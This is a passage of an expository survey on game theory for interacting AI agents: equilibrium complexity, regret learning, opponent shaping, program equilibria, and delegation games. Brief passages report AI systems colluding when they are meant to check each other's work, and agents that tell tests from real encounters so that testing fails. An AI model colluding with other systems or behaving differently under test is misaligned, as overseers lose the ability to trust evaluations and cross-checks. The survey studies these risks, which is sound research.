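Games with many successive moves also have very large payoff tables. An agent with 30 two-way decisions has over a billion complete plans, each needing its own row. Cheval, Horn and colleagues proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) that finding some correlated equilibrium over complete plans is in PPAD, even when the input is only the game tree. The problem is therefore no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a payoff table, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for solving it exactly. Deciding whether any such equilibrium exceeds a given total payoff is much harder. Horn proved in 2026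 that it is EXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on any unproved assumption.

### Approximate equilibrium

In 2003, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found a simple algorithm for two players who will accept an ε-Nash equilibrium, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To justify it, they start from any exact equilibrium, draw $k$ actions at random from each player's policy, and have each player choose uniformly from its own $k$ draws. The chance that this changes the expected payoff of a given action by more than ε/2 is at most $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. With $N$ actions per player, a sample of order $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ is therefore enough to keep all the changes within ε/2 at once. Every sampled action was a best response in the exact equilibrium, so its payoff is now within ε of the best available.

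Some ε-Nash equilibrium therefore consists of two short lists of actions, and a program can find it by trying every pair of lists, which takes time $N^{O((\log N)/\varepsilon^2)}$. For a fixed ε this is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only logarithmically with $N$. The algorithm is of theoretical interest only, since with 100 actions and ε = 0.1 the formula gives lists with hundreds of entries.

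Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD, Rubinstein proved that for some constant ε, no algorithm can do much better. Under this hypothesis, solving End-of-a-Line takes time $2^{\tilde{\Omega}(n)}$, where $n$ is the size of the circuits and the tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than $n$ by a factor of a power of $\log n$. Rubinstein turns an End-of-a-Line problem of size $n$ into a game with roughly $N = 2^{\sqrt{n}}$ actions per player. Then $\log_2 N = \sqrt{n}$, so $N^{\log_2 N} = 2^n$, and a much faster algorithm for the game would solve End-of-a-Line in much less than $2^n$ time.

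Nash used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that equilibria exist. The construction goes in the other direction and uses equilibria to find fixed points. Alice's policy encodes a point $x$ and Bob's encodes a point $y$. Alice earns more the closer $x$ is to $y$, and Bob earns more the closer $y$ is to $f(x)$, where $f$ is a function built from the circuits. At an equilibrium, neither can earn more by changing only their own policy, so $x = y = f(x)$. This makes $x$ a fixed point of $f$, which in turn gives an end of a line.

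Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best guarantee for two players is ε ≈ 0.3095. In the booking game, where payoffs range from 0 to 5, that would allow an agent to forgo a gain of about 1.55. Lone aggression would then count as an approximate equilibrium, because its victim forgoes a gain of only 1. The known guarantees get worse with more players, and Deng and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable if ETH for PPAD is true. If it is, then for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium, whereas at ε = 1 any set of policies qualifies as one.

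The search over short lists is also close to optimal when ε shrinks as the game grows. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, proved this assuming ETH for PPAD and a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD, which is roughly that satisfying most of the local constraints in a problem of this type is as hard as solving the problem. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that the original conjecture requires a translation that enlarges the problem only slightly more than linearly. OpenAI has announced a proof of that version. If the proof is correct, Golowich's bound depends only on ETH for PPAD.

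### Good equilibria and the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A designer usually wants a good equilibrium, and this requirement adds a separate difficulty to finding one. *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium…* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2014) studied approximate Nash equilibria with high welfare, meaning the total payoff to the players, excluding outsiders. It showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one would solve SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{\tilde{O}(\sqrt{n})}$. That running time would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that SAT with three variables per clause (3-SAT) requires time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$.

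That hypothesis is false. OpenAI refuted it on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered and which has a formal proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

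Once $n$ is large enough, the exponent is smaller than any fixed multiple of $n$ but still exceeds $n^{0.99}$. A polynomial algorithm for good equilibria would bring it down to about $n^{0.5}$. Brunner and colleagues therefore propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. It is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ for any constant $\delta > 0$. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis, but an algorithm with an exponent near $\sqrt{n}$ would contradict it. So it is still reasonable to believe that no polynomial algorithm finds approximate equilibria with good welfare, though the belief now depends on a weaker hypothesis.

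The exact lower bound does become weaker. Braverman and colleagues' game has about $N = 2^{\sqrt{n}}$ actions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. An algorithm that ran in time $N^{(\log N)^{1-\delta}}$ would solve SAT in time about $2^{n^{1-\delta/2}}$, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis excludes. Building the game takes more than polynomial time, but Brunner and colleagues' transfer theorem allows for that. Saving only a logarithmic factor in the exponent, as in $N^{\log N/\log\log N}$, would no longer contradict the hypothesis.

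The new SAT algorithms do not refute ETH for PPAD as stated. Deng and colleagues point out that it already allows for savings of logarithmic factors in the exponent, and the new algorithms save no more than that. One can also check this by writing the two circuits as a logical formula, which turns End-of-a-Line into a SAT problem of about the same size. The new algorithms apply to that problem, but they leave an exponent of $n$ divided by less than $\log n$. If someone refuted the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which also still stands, the same translation would let their algorithm solve End-of-a-Line in time about $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$, and ETH for PPAD would fail too.

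| Hypothesis | Content | Status in December 2026 | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 3-SAT takes time $2^{cn}$ | False | The original bound for good equilibria |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | 3-SAT takes more than $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ | Open | The slightly weaker bound for good equilibria |
| ETH for PPAD | End-of-a-Line takes about $2^n$ | Open | Bounds for finding any approximate Nash equilibrium |
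| PCP for PPAD | Satisfying most constraints is as hard as solving the problem | Proof announced | Golowich's bound for shrinking ε, together with ETH for PPAD |

None of this affects practice yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is identical to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

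### Markov games

A one-round game is a special case of a Markov game, so finding a Markov perfect equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Whether correlation makes the problem easy again depends on whether the policy may change over time. In 2022 Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved that in discounted games with two agents, it is PPAD-hard to find even a rough approximation to a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the policy is the same at every step. Their proof uses turn-based games, where only one agent acts in each state. A mediator therefore has no simultaneous moves to coordinate, and the problem is as hard as finding an equilibrium in independent policies.

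The problem becomes tractable if the policy can depend on the time step and the game has a known last step. An algorithm solves one linear program for each state at the last step, uses the results as the values of reaching those states, and repeats this for each earlier step. A discounted game without an end can be cut off with little error. At γ = 0.9, the steps after the first 100 carry less than 0.003% of the total weight. The payoff table at each state must still be small enough to write down.

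### What regret guarantees

Agents seldom have the whole payoff table, so in practice they have to learn from play. Let $a^t$ be the joint action in round $t$ of a repeated game. Agent $i$'s external regret after $T$ rounds compares what it earned with what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the others:

$$R_i^{\text{ext}} = \max_{a_i'} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(a_i', a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t) \right]$$

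Swap regret uses a more demanding comparison. It considers every rule φ that replaces each action by some other action, such as "whenever I played rock, play paper instead":

$$R_i^{\text{swap}} = \max_{\varphi} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(\varphi(a_i^t), a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t) \right]$$

The link to equilibrium takes only a few lines to prove. Let $\sigma_T(a)$ be the fraction of rounds in which the agents played the joint action $a$. Grouping identical rounds together gives

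$$R_i^{\text{ext}} = \max_{a_i'} \sum_a \sigma_T(a) \left[ u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a) \right]$$

If every agent's external regret is at most ε, then no agent could gain more than ε by committing to one action against $\sigma_T$, so $\sigma_T$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium with an error of ε. For swap regret, the relevant case is a rule φ that replaces one action $b$ with $b'$ and leaves the others unchanged. Agent $i$'s gain from φ is a sum over only the joint actions in which it played $b$, and a correlated equilibrium requires that this sum not be positive. If all swap regrets go to zero, every such condition holds in the limit. In both cases the equilibrium is a property of the whole record of play, and the agents' policies in the last round may be very different from it.

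Low regret is easy to achieve, but the learner must randomize. If a learner is deterministic, an opponent who knows its algorithm can set the payoff of the chosen action to 0 and of all others to 1 in every round, which leaves a regret per round of at least 1/2. Exponential weights avoids this by choosing actions at random in proportion to their weights, and raising each action's weight according to the payoff it would have given. Hartline bounds its expected regret per round by $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ over $T$ rounds, for $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and $h$, provided that the learner sees the payoff every action would have given.

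In the booking game, this bound is about 0.26 after 1,000 rounds and 0.026 after 100,000. Aggression always earns at least 1 more than restraint, so an agent's regret is at least the fraction of rounds in which it was restrained. Agents with low regret must therefore be aggressive in almost every round.

Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any method with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The learner runs one copy of the method for each action. Copy $b$ chooses probabilities for the actions that would replace $b$, and its payoffs are multiplied by the learner's probability of playing $b$. The learner plays each action with a probability that doesn't change when all these replacements are made, so copy $b$'s external regret measures the gain from replacing $b$ with another action.

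In repeated games, regret doesn't account for how other agents would have reacted to different moves, because it holds their past moves fixed. Two grim-trigger agents who are always restrained earn 3 each per round. Each has an external regret of 2 per round, because aggression would have earned 5 against the rival's recorded moves. But the rival would have retaliated after one round. An agent that drives this regret to zero therefore gives up mutual restraint, which serves it well.

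### Why learning may never settle at a Nash equilibrium

In two-player zero-sum games, if each player's external regret is at most ε, the players' average policies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. This result is the theoretical basis of several programs that reached expert level at poker.

The result does not extend to other games. A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments don't depend on the other agents' payoffs, which rival companies would rarely reveal. *Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) cites results by Hart and Mas-Colell in 2003 and by Milionis and colleagues in 2023 that no uncoupled learning dynamics can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game. This is partly because the agents lack information about each other's payoffs. Two games can have the same payoffs for agent 1 but different equilibrium policies for it, because agent 2's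 payoffs differ. If agent 1 is uncoupled and observes the same play in both games, it must adjust in the same way each time. The 2003 theorem concerns smooth adjustment to current play. Researchers later found uncoupled procedures that do get close to equilibrium, but only by trying policies at random until no agent wants to switch. Computational hardness is a further obstacle, because if simple learners always reached a Nash equilibrium quickly, simulating them would be a fast way to compute one.

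Even in zero-sum games, it is only the averages that converge. Suppose that both players in matching pennies use exponential weights and see their expected payoffs. Let $x$ and $y$ be their probabilities of heads, and let $p = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and $q = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$. With learning rate η, each round changes these by

$$p \leftarrow p + 4\eta\left(y - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad q \leftarrow q - 4\eta\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

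The function $F = \ln\cosh(p/2) + \ln\cosh(q/2)$ measures distance from equilibrium. It is 0 when both players show heads half the time and positive everywhere else. Its gradient has components $x - \frac{1}{2}$ in the direction $p$ and $y - \frac{1}{2}$ in the direction $q$. Each learning step is at right angles to this gradient, so it starts out along a contour of $F$. Because the contours curve inwards, a straight step ends outside the contour it started on. Play therefore moves further from equilibrium in every round unless it began at equilibrium. Near the centre with η = 0.1, the players complete a circuit about every 63 rounds, and each circuit takes them about 37% further out.

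The average of $x$ over many rounds can still be close to 1/2, which is why the regret guarantee holds. But a developer who stops training and deploys the final policies gets one point on the cycle, which an opponent could exploit. To benefit from the guarantee, the developer has to save and deploy the average.

### Faster learning in self-play

The bound for exponential weights holds against any opponent, however hostile. When all the agents use the same cautious learning rule, each one's payoffs change only as fast as the others' policies, so the last round is a good prediction of the next. "Optimistic" algorithms exploit this by giving extra weight to the most recent payoffs. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, compare the resulting bounds on each agent's total regret over $T$ rounds, with $n$ agents and at most $d$ actions each. Constant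 factors are left out:

| Year | Method | Total regret in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Exponential weights | $\sqrt{T \log d}$ |
| 2015 | Optimistic regularised learning | $\sqrt{n}\,\log d \; T^{1/4}$ |
| 2021 | Optimistic exponential weights | $n \log d \, \log^4 T$ |
| 2025 | Cautious Optimism | $n \log^2 d \, \log T$ |
| 2026 | High-order optimism | $n^3 \log^2 d$ |
| 2026 | Multiplicative optimism | $\sqrt{n}\, \log d$ |

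The 2025 method slows an agent's learning when its regret becomes very negative, meaning it has done much better than any fixed action would have. Otherwise, its negative regret can offset another agent's high regret in the calculation, which uses sums over all agents. Different agents can use different versions of the method. In the 2026 results, total regret no longer grows with $T$, so the error of the coarse correlated equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

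Soleymani and Piliouras's full bound is $96\sqrt{n}(2 + \log d)$, or about 366 for two agents with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. To guarantee an error of 0.001, the agents need about 366,000 rounds, compared with 2.8 million under Hartline's bound for exponential weights. At an error of 0.01, the older bound requires fewer rounds. The new guarantee assumes that every agent follows the same rule and sees its exact expected payoff from each action. For agents from competing companies, a separate safeguard limits regret to the older order of $\sqrt{T}$. Faster learning does not improve the outcome, and in the booking game these agents would reach mutual aggression sooner.

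### How noise selects an equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, which one the agents reach depends on how they learn. Garrido-Merchán reports that noisy independent learning tends towards the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if another equilibrium gives every agent a higher reward. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer one when an agent is unsure what the other will do.

The repeated booking game shows the difference. Suppose each agent considers only two policies, grim trigger and constant aggression. An agent's return, converted to an average per round, is:

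| | Rival uses grim trigger | Rival is always aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 3 | γ |
| **Always aggressive** | 5 − 4γ | 1 |

When γ is above 1/2, the agents are in equilibrium if both use grim trigger or if both are always aggressive. An agent that switches to the other policy while its partner does not loses $4\gamma - 2$ if both were using grim trigger, and $1 - \gamma$ if both were always aggressive. If one agent at a time reconsiders and picks each policy with probability proportional to $e^{\text{payoff}/\tau}$, where the temperature τ sets the amount of noise, then the long-run share of time the agents spend in each pair of policies is proportional to $e^{(4\gamma-2)/\tau}$ for the grim-trigger pair, $e^{(1-\gamma)/\tau}$ for the aggressive pair, and 1 for each mismatched pair.

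The two exponents are equal at γ = 0.6. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, both agents use grim trigger 99% of the time. With γ = 0.55, both use the always-aggressive strategy 91% of the time, although mutual restraint is still an equilibrium and yields three times the reward. A γ between 0.5 and 0.6 is high enough to sustain restraint but too low for noisy learners to favour it. The percentages are long-run figures. When the noise is small, agents rarely leave either equilibrium, so the outcome of a short training run depends mostly on where it started.

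A designer can also use noise deliberately. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that teams of language models are unstable because nothing determines which of several workable conventions they will follow. They reward each agent for keeping its policy random. If this reward is large enough compared with the agents' influence on each other, only one equilibrium remains. Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, their method outperformed comparable methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points when it adjusted only the prompts, and by 8.5 when it trained the models. They acknowledge that the condition for a unique equilibrium can be too conservative for large language models, and treat it mainly as a design principle.

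A unique equilibrium can still be bad. In the two-policy booking game with τ = 0.3, the randomness bonus leaves a single equilibrium at both γ = 0.7 and γ = 0.55. Each agent uses grim trigger 91% of the time at γ = 0.7 but only 30% of the time at γ = 0.55.

### Anticipating how others learn

The learners described so far treat the others' behaviour as given and adapt to it. An agent can do better by considering how its own behaviour will change what the others learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, LOLA, in 2018. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the adjustable parameters of two agents' policies. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent assumes that the other is about to take a learning step of size η, and raises its return after that step:

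$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\big) \;\approx\; V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + \eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big) \cdot \big(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\big)$$

The added term is large when the changes that benefit agent 2 also benefit agent 1. Agent 1 therefore looks for policies under which agent 2 gets more reward by doing what agent 1 wants. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners learned to defect, while two LOLA agents learned to cooperate through tit-for-tat.

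Shaping can also produce unequal outcomes. Suppose one booking agent is aggressive every other Friday and becomes permanently aggressive if its rival is ever aggressive. At γ = 0.9, the rival's best response is to be restrained every week. The shaping agent then averages 4 per round, the rival 1.5 and the outsiders −1. Welfare is 4.5, compared with −2 under mutual aggression, but most of the gain goes to the shaping agent. If both agents use this strategy on the same Fridays, each triggers the other's retaliation and they are aggressive forever.

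The two kinds of regret offer different protection against shaping. A leader who commits to a fixed policy, against a follower who best responds, can secure what economists call the Stackelberg payoff. Hartline reviews proofs that a leader can sometimes get more than this from a learner with low external regret, but never from one with low swap regret, a difference that also matters for pricing algorithms. A small example shows how such manipulation works (the leader's payoff comes first):

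| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader plays down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed policy earns the leader more than 0. The learner will choose right only if the leader plays up at least half the time, and right then pays the leader 0 or less on average. But suppose the leader plays up for 500 rounds and down for the next 500, and the learner favours whichever action has the highest total so far, as exponential weights does. After the first 500 rounds, left has a total of 50, right has 0 and middle has −500. Left's total drops below 0 after 50 more rounds, while middle's takes all 500 to return to 0. The learner therefore plays right for about 450 rounds, and the leader earns 2 in each.

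The learner's total is about 0, and no single action would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds, so it has almost no external regret. Its swap regret is high because playing middle whenever it played right would have earned 1 in each of those 450 rounds. A learner with low swap regret would have switched to middle. In the booking game, such a learner would also become aggressive against a rival that uses grim trigger, because neither kind of regret accounts for retaliation.

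## When deployers choose the agents

So far the agents have been the players. But a deployer chose each booking agent and its reward, and that choice is strategic too, so we can treat the deployers as the players instead. A deployer's move is the agent it sends, and its payoff is what it gets when the agents interact.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, call this the agent-design game. Deployer $i$ has a set $A_i$ of agents it could send, which may differ in underlying model, prompt, training or tools. Once every deployer has picked one, deployer $i$ receives $u_i(a)$, its expected payoff from the interaction of the chosen agents $a = (a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, minus the cost of its own agent. At a Nash equilibrium, no deployer would gain by sending a different agent.

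If the available agents were exactly the fixed policies, the design game would be the same as the original game. It differs when agents keep learning after release or can observe how their opponents work.

In Madmon and Tennenholtz's main example, two deployers send agents to negotiate a contract. Each chooses a strong or a cheap model, and deployer 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the negotiation more efficient but also shifts bargaining power to deployer 2. In each cell, deployer 1's payoff comes first:

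| | Deployer 1: strong | Deployer 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployer 2: strong, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Deployer 2: cheap, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Deployer 2: strong, tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Deployer 2: cheap, tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The cheap model is always better for deployer 1, and the cheap model with the tool is always better for deployer 2. They each earn 3.90 this way, although both would have earned more if they had both chosen the strong model without the tool.

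### Why a deployer may misstate its own interest

It seems obvious that a deployer should give its agent a reward that matches its own interest. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show that this can be a mistake when the agents learn by minimising regret. The table below follows one of their examples:

| | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
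| **Agent 1 plays top** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Agent 1 plays bottom** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Deployer 1 always earns one more from bottom than from top. An agent with deployer 1's true payoffs therefore learns to play bottom, agent 2 learns to play left, and each deployer gets 2. If deployer 1 instead sends an agent whose reward is always highest for top, agent 2 learns to play right and deployer 1 gets 3. Deployer 1 gains even though its agent chooses the worse action in every round, because that choice changes what agent 2 learns.

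Economists call this commitment, and it works only if the other side adapts. Against an agent that always plays left, committing to top would lower deployer 1's payoff from 2 to 1. Kolumbus and Nisan consider a deployer that has a dominant strategy and can misreport its payoffs to its own agent freely enough. They prove that it gains by misreporting whenever the Stackelberg outcome, where it commits first, differs from the equilibrium under honest reporting.

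When both deployers misreport to their agents, both can lose. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose agents choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report their costs honestly, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If only firm 1 misreports, giving its cost as 3/8, its agent produces 1/4, the rival's agent cuts back to 1/8, and firm 1 earns 1/32. But in the equilibrium of this reporting game, both firms report 2/5 and each earns only 1/50. The price falls from 2/3 to 3/5, and buyers gain more than the firms lose, so total welfare rises from about 0.111 to 0.12.

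### Agents that read each other's code

An unconditional commitment to restraint would not help a deployer in the single-round booking game, because the rival would still earn more from aggression. The commitment has to depend on what the rival does. In the repeated game, agents can respond to the rival's past actions, which they remember. In a single round, they can respond to the rival's code if each agent reads the other's before acting. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which deployers submit programs that receive each other's code as input.

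The simplest cooperative example is a program that is restrained if the opponent's code is identical to its own and aggressive otherwise. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) traces the idea to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. If both booking deployers submit this program, each earns 3. A deployer that submits anything else faces an aggressive rival and earns at most 1. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium even though the agents never meet again.

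This equilibrium is fragile because renaming one variable in one copy would make both programs aggressive. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that AI systems from different organisations may need very different code. Later designs therefore examine what the opponent will do instead of how its code is written.

One such program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies this program under the name DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". No opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. When it meets a copy of itself, the reasoning looks circular, since each program cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will.

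Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. The system can prove that if P had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the argument still works with a limit on proof length, as long as the limit is high enough.

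A simpler repair is to have each program simulate the other, but two programs that each began by running the other would never finish. Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot avoids this by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulating the opponent and copying its action. With ε = 1%, a chain of simulations between two copies lasts about 100 runs on average and always ends in cooperation, which each program in the chain then copies. In the booking game, a deployer that sent a purely aggressive agent against this program would earn $0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.04$ instead of 3.

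Readable code makes good equilibria possible but doesn't remove the bad ones. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that program games have a folk theorem, which gives them as wide a range of equilibrium payoffs as repeated games. Duclaux and colleagues listed the equilibria of a prisoner's dilemma in which deployers choose among eight programs. In some equilibria both sides always cooperate, in one both cooperate 11/18 of the time, and in others both always defect. When the researchers simulated populations in which higher-earning programs spread, every population ended in full cooperation.

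These results assume that each program observes its opponent accurately. Duclaux and colleagues also consider deployers who can make their agents take any action without changing what the opponent observes. If both deployers can do this, the pure program equilibria produce the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the booking game means mutual aggression. Testing an agent before dealing with it has the same weakness if the agent can distinguish tests from real encounters.

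Language models can read short strategy programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84% of the time even after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. But a language-model agent's behaviour depends mostly on its neural network's weights, which are much harder to interpret than a short program.

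Whether such cooperation is good depends on who else it affects. Restraint between booking agents helps the diners, but Duclaux and colleagues worry about AI systems that collude when they are supposed to check each other's work.

### Agents from different equilibria

Even deployers who want to cooperate may disagree about what their agents should cooperate on. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, has described two ways this can go wrong. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, starts from two guarantees that deployers would like, neither of which any one of them can secure alone. The agents' behaviour should be optimal by a standard of welfare that all the deployers accept, and no deployer should gain by sending a different agent.

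Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, provide a small example in which two separately trained agents must choose the same option to earn anything:

| | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Matching on B and matching on S are both equilibria. Suppose deployer 1 trains its agent to maximize the total payoff, and deployer 2 trains its agent to maximize the lower of the two payoffs. Agent 1 will insist on B because its payoffs total 5, compared with 4 for S. Agent 2 will insist on S because its lower payoff is 2, compared with 1 for B. Each agent plays its part of an equilibrium that its deployer can defend as fair, but both earn 0 in every round because their choices don't match.

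Agreeing on a standard of welfare may not be enough. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two deployers choose whether their agents will communicate in free-form language or a structured format. If both choose free-form language, the first deployer gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, these payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, each loses 2. Both matches total 8, so deployers who agree to maximise the total still have to settle on a format.

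Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can follow several standards and switch between them to find one that both sides accept. In their experiments, this significantly increased cooperation. But a deployer can exploit the other side's flexibility. If agent 2 will accept either option in the table, deployer 1 does best by sending an agent that insists on B. If deployer 2 sends an agent that insists on the other option, both again get 0.

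### Agents with different prior beliefs

Clifton's other problem arises when agents start from different beliefs about each other. One agent demands resources from another under threat, and the target cannot tell whether the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target loses 20 if it gives in and 100 if the threat is carried out. It should give in if it puts the probability of commitment above 0.2. A threatener that can commit will do so only if it expects the target to give in, and it assumes that the target shares its prior.

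| Threatener's prior | Target's prior | What happens | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | The threatener commits and the target gives in | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | The threatener does not commit | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | The threatener commits and the target refuses | 100 |

In the last row, the threatener carries out its threat, which is the worst outcome for both sides in Clifton's example. Either prior could be reasonable, because agents rarely have much evidence about each other's private commitments. With a shared prior, the threatener never has to carry out the threat, but the two deployers would prefer different priors. If the agents reported their beliefs and used the average, the target would have a reason to understate its own. Clifton suggests that deployers agree in advance on a method for deriving beliefs from data that both agents can see.

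Deployers who could agree on everything might as well build one agent together. Clifton accepts that this would remove the problem but doubts it will always happen, so also considers partial agreements, such as using a common bargaining procedure only in the highest-stakes encounters.

### Delegation games

In the two failures that Clifton describes, each agent does what its deployer intended. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, allow for agents that do not. A delegation game has two sets of payoffs for the same actions, one for the agents and one for their deployers. In their example, two self-driving cars each take either the autobahn (A) or a beachfront road (B):

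| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' rewards | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car earns more on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get 2 and 3. The passengers would do best with car 1 on the beachfront and car 2 on the autobahn. If the cars' rewards matched the passengers' payoffs, that outcome would be an equilibrium, but so would the reverse, which gives the passengers only 3 each.

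Sourbut and colleagues separate the possible faults with four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | The agent has the same preferences as its deployer |
| Individual capability (IC) | The agent plays a best response to the others |
| Collective alignment (CA) | All the agents have the same preferences |
| Collective capability (CC) | The agents lose no welfare by failing to cooperate |

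Three of these measures limit how far the deployers fall short of the best average payoff available to them. Let $\hat{w}_\star$ be that best average and $\hat{w}$ the average they actually get. If all the agents' rewards are on the same scale relative to their deployers' payoffs, then

$$\hat{w}_\star - \hat{w} \;\leq\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}_i\,(1 - \mathrm{IA}_i) \;+\; r\Big[(w_0 - w_\varepsilon) + (1 - \mathrm{CC})(w_\star - w_0)\Big]$$

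Here $\hat{m}_i$ is the strength of deployer $i$'s preferences, $r$ converts the agents' rewards to the deployers' scale, and $K$ is a constant that depends on how one measures differences in preferences. The other symbols are average rewards for the agents: $w_\star$ is the highest they could achieve, $w_0$ is what they get in the worst Nash equilibrium, and $w_\varepsilon$ is the lowest they could get when they make mistakes as large as their individual capabilities allow. The three terms therefore reflect misaligned agents, individual mistakes and failures to cooperate.

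Collective alignment limits a different gap, the one between the best available outcome and the ideal in which every deployer gets its favourite outcome at once. If we compute collective alignment from the deployers' own preferences, this gap is at most $K(1 - \mathrm{CA})\sum_i \hat{m}_i / n$.

The single-round booking game shows why controlling each agent is not enough. Both agents are individually perfectly aligned and capable, yet in the only equilibrium both act aggressively. Nearly identical preferences don't guarantee a good outcome either. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower choice. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for making the lower choice, which they split if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to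 6 gets 10. The same incentive exists at every level above 0, so in the only equilibrium both choose 0 and get 2.

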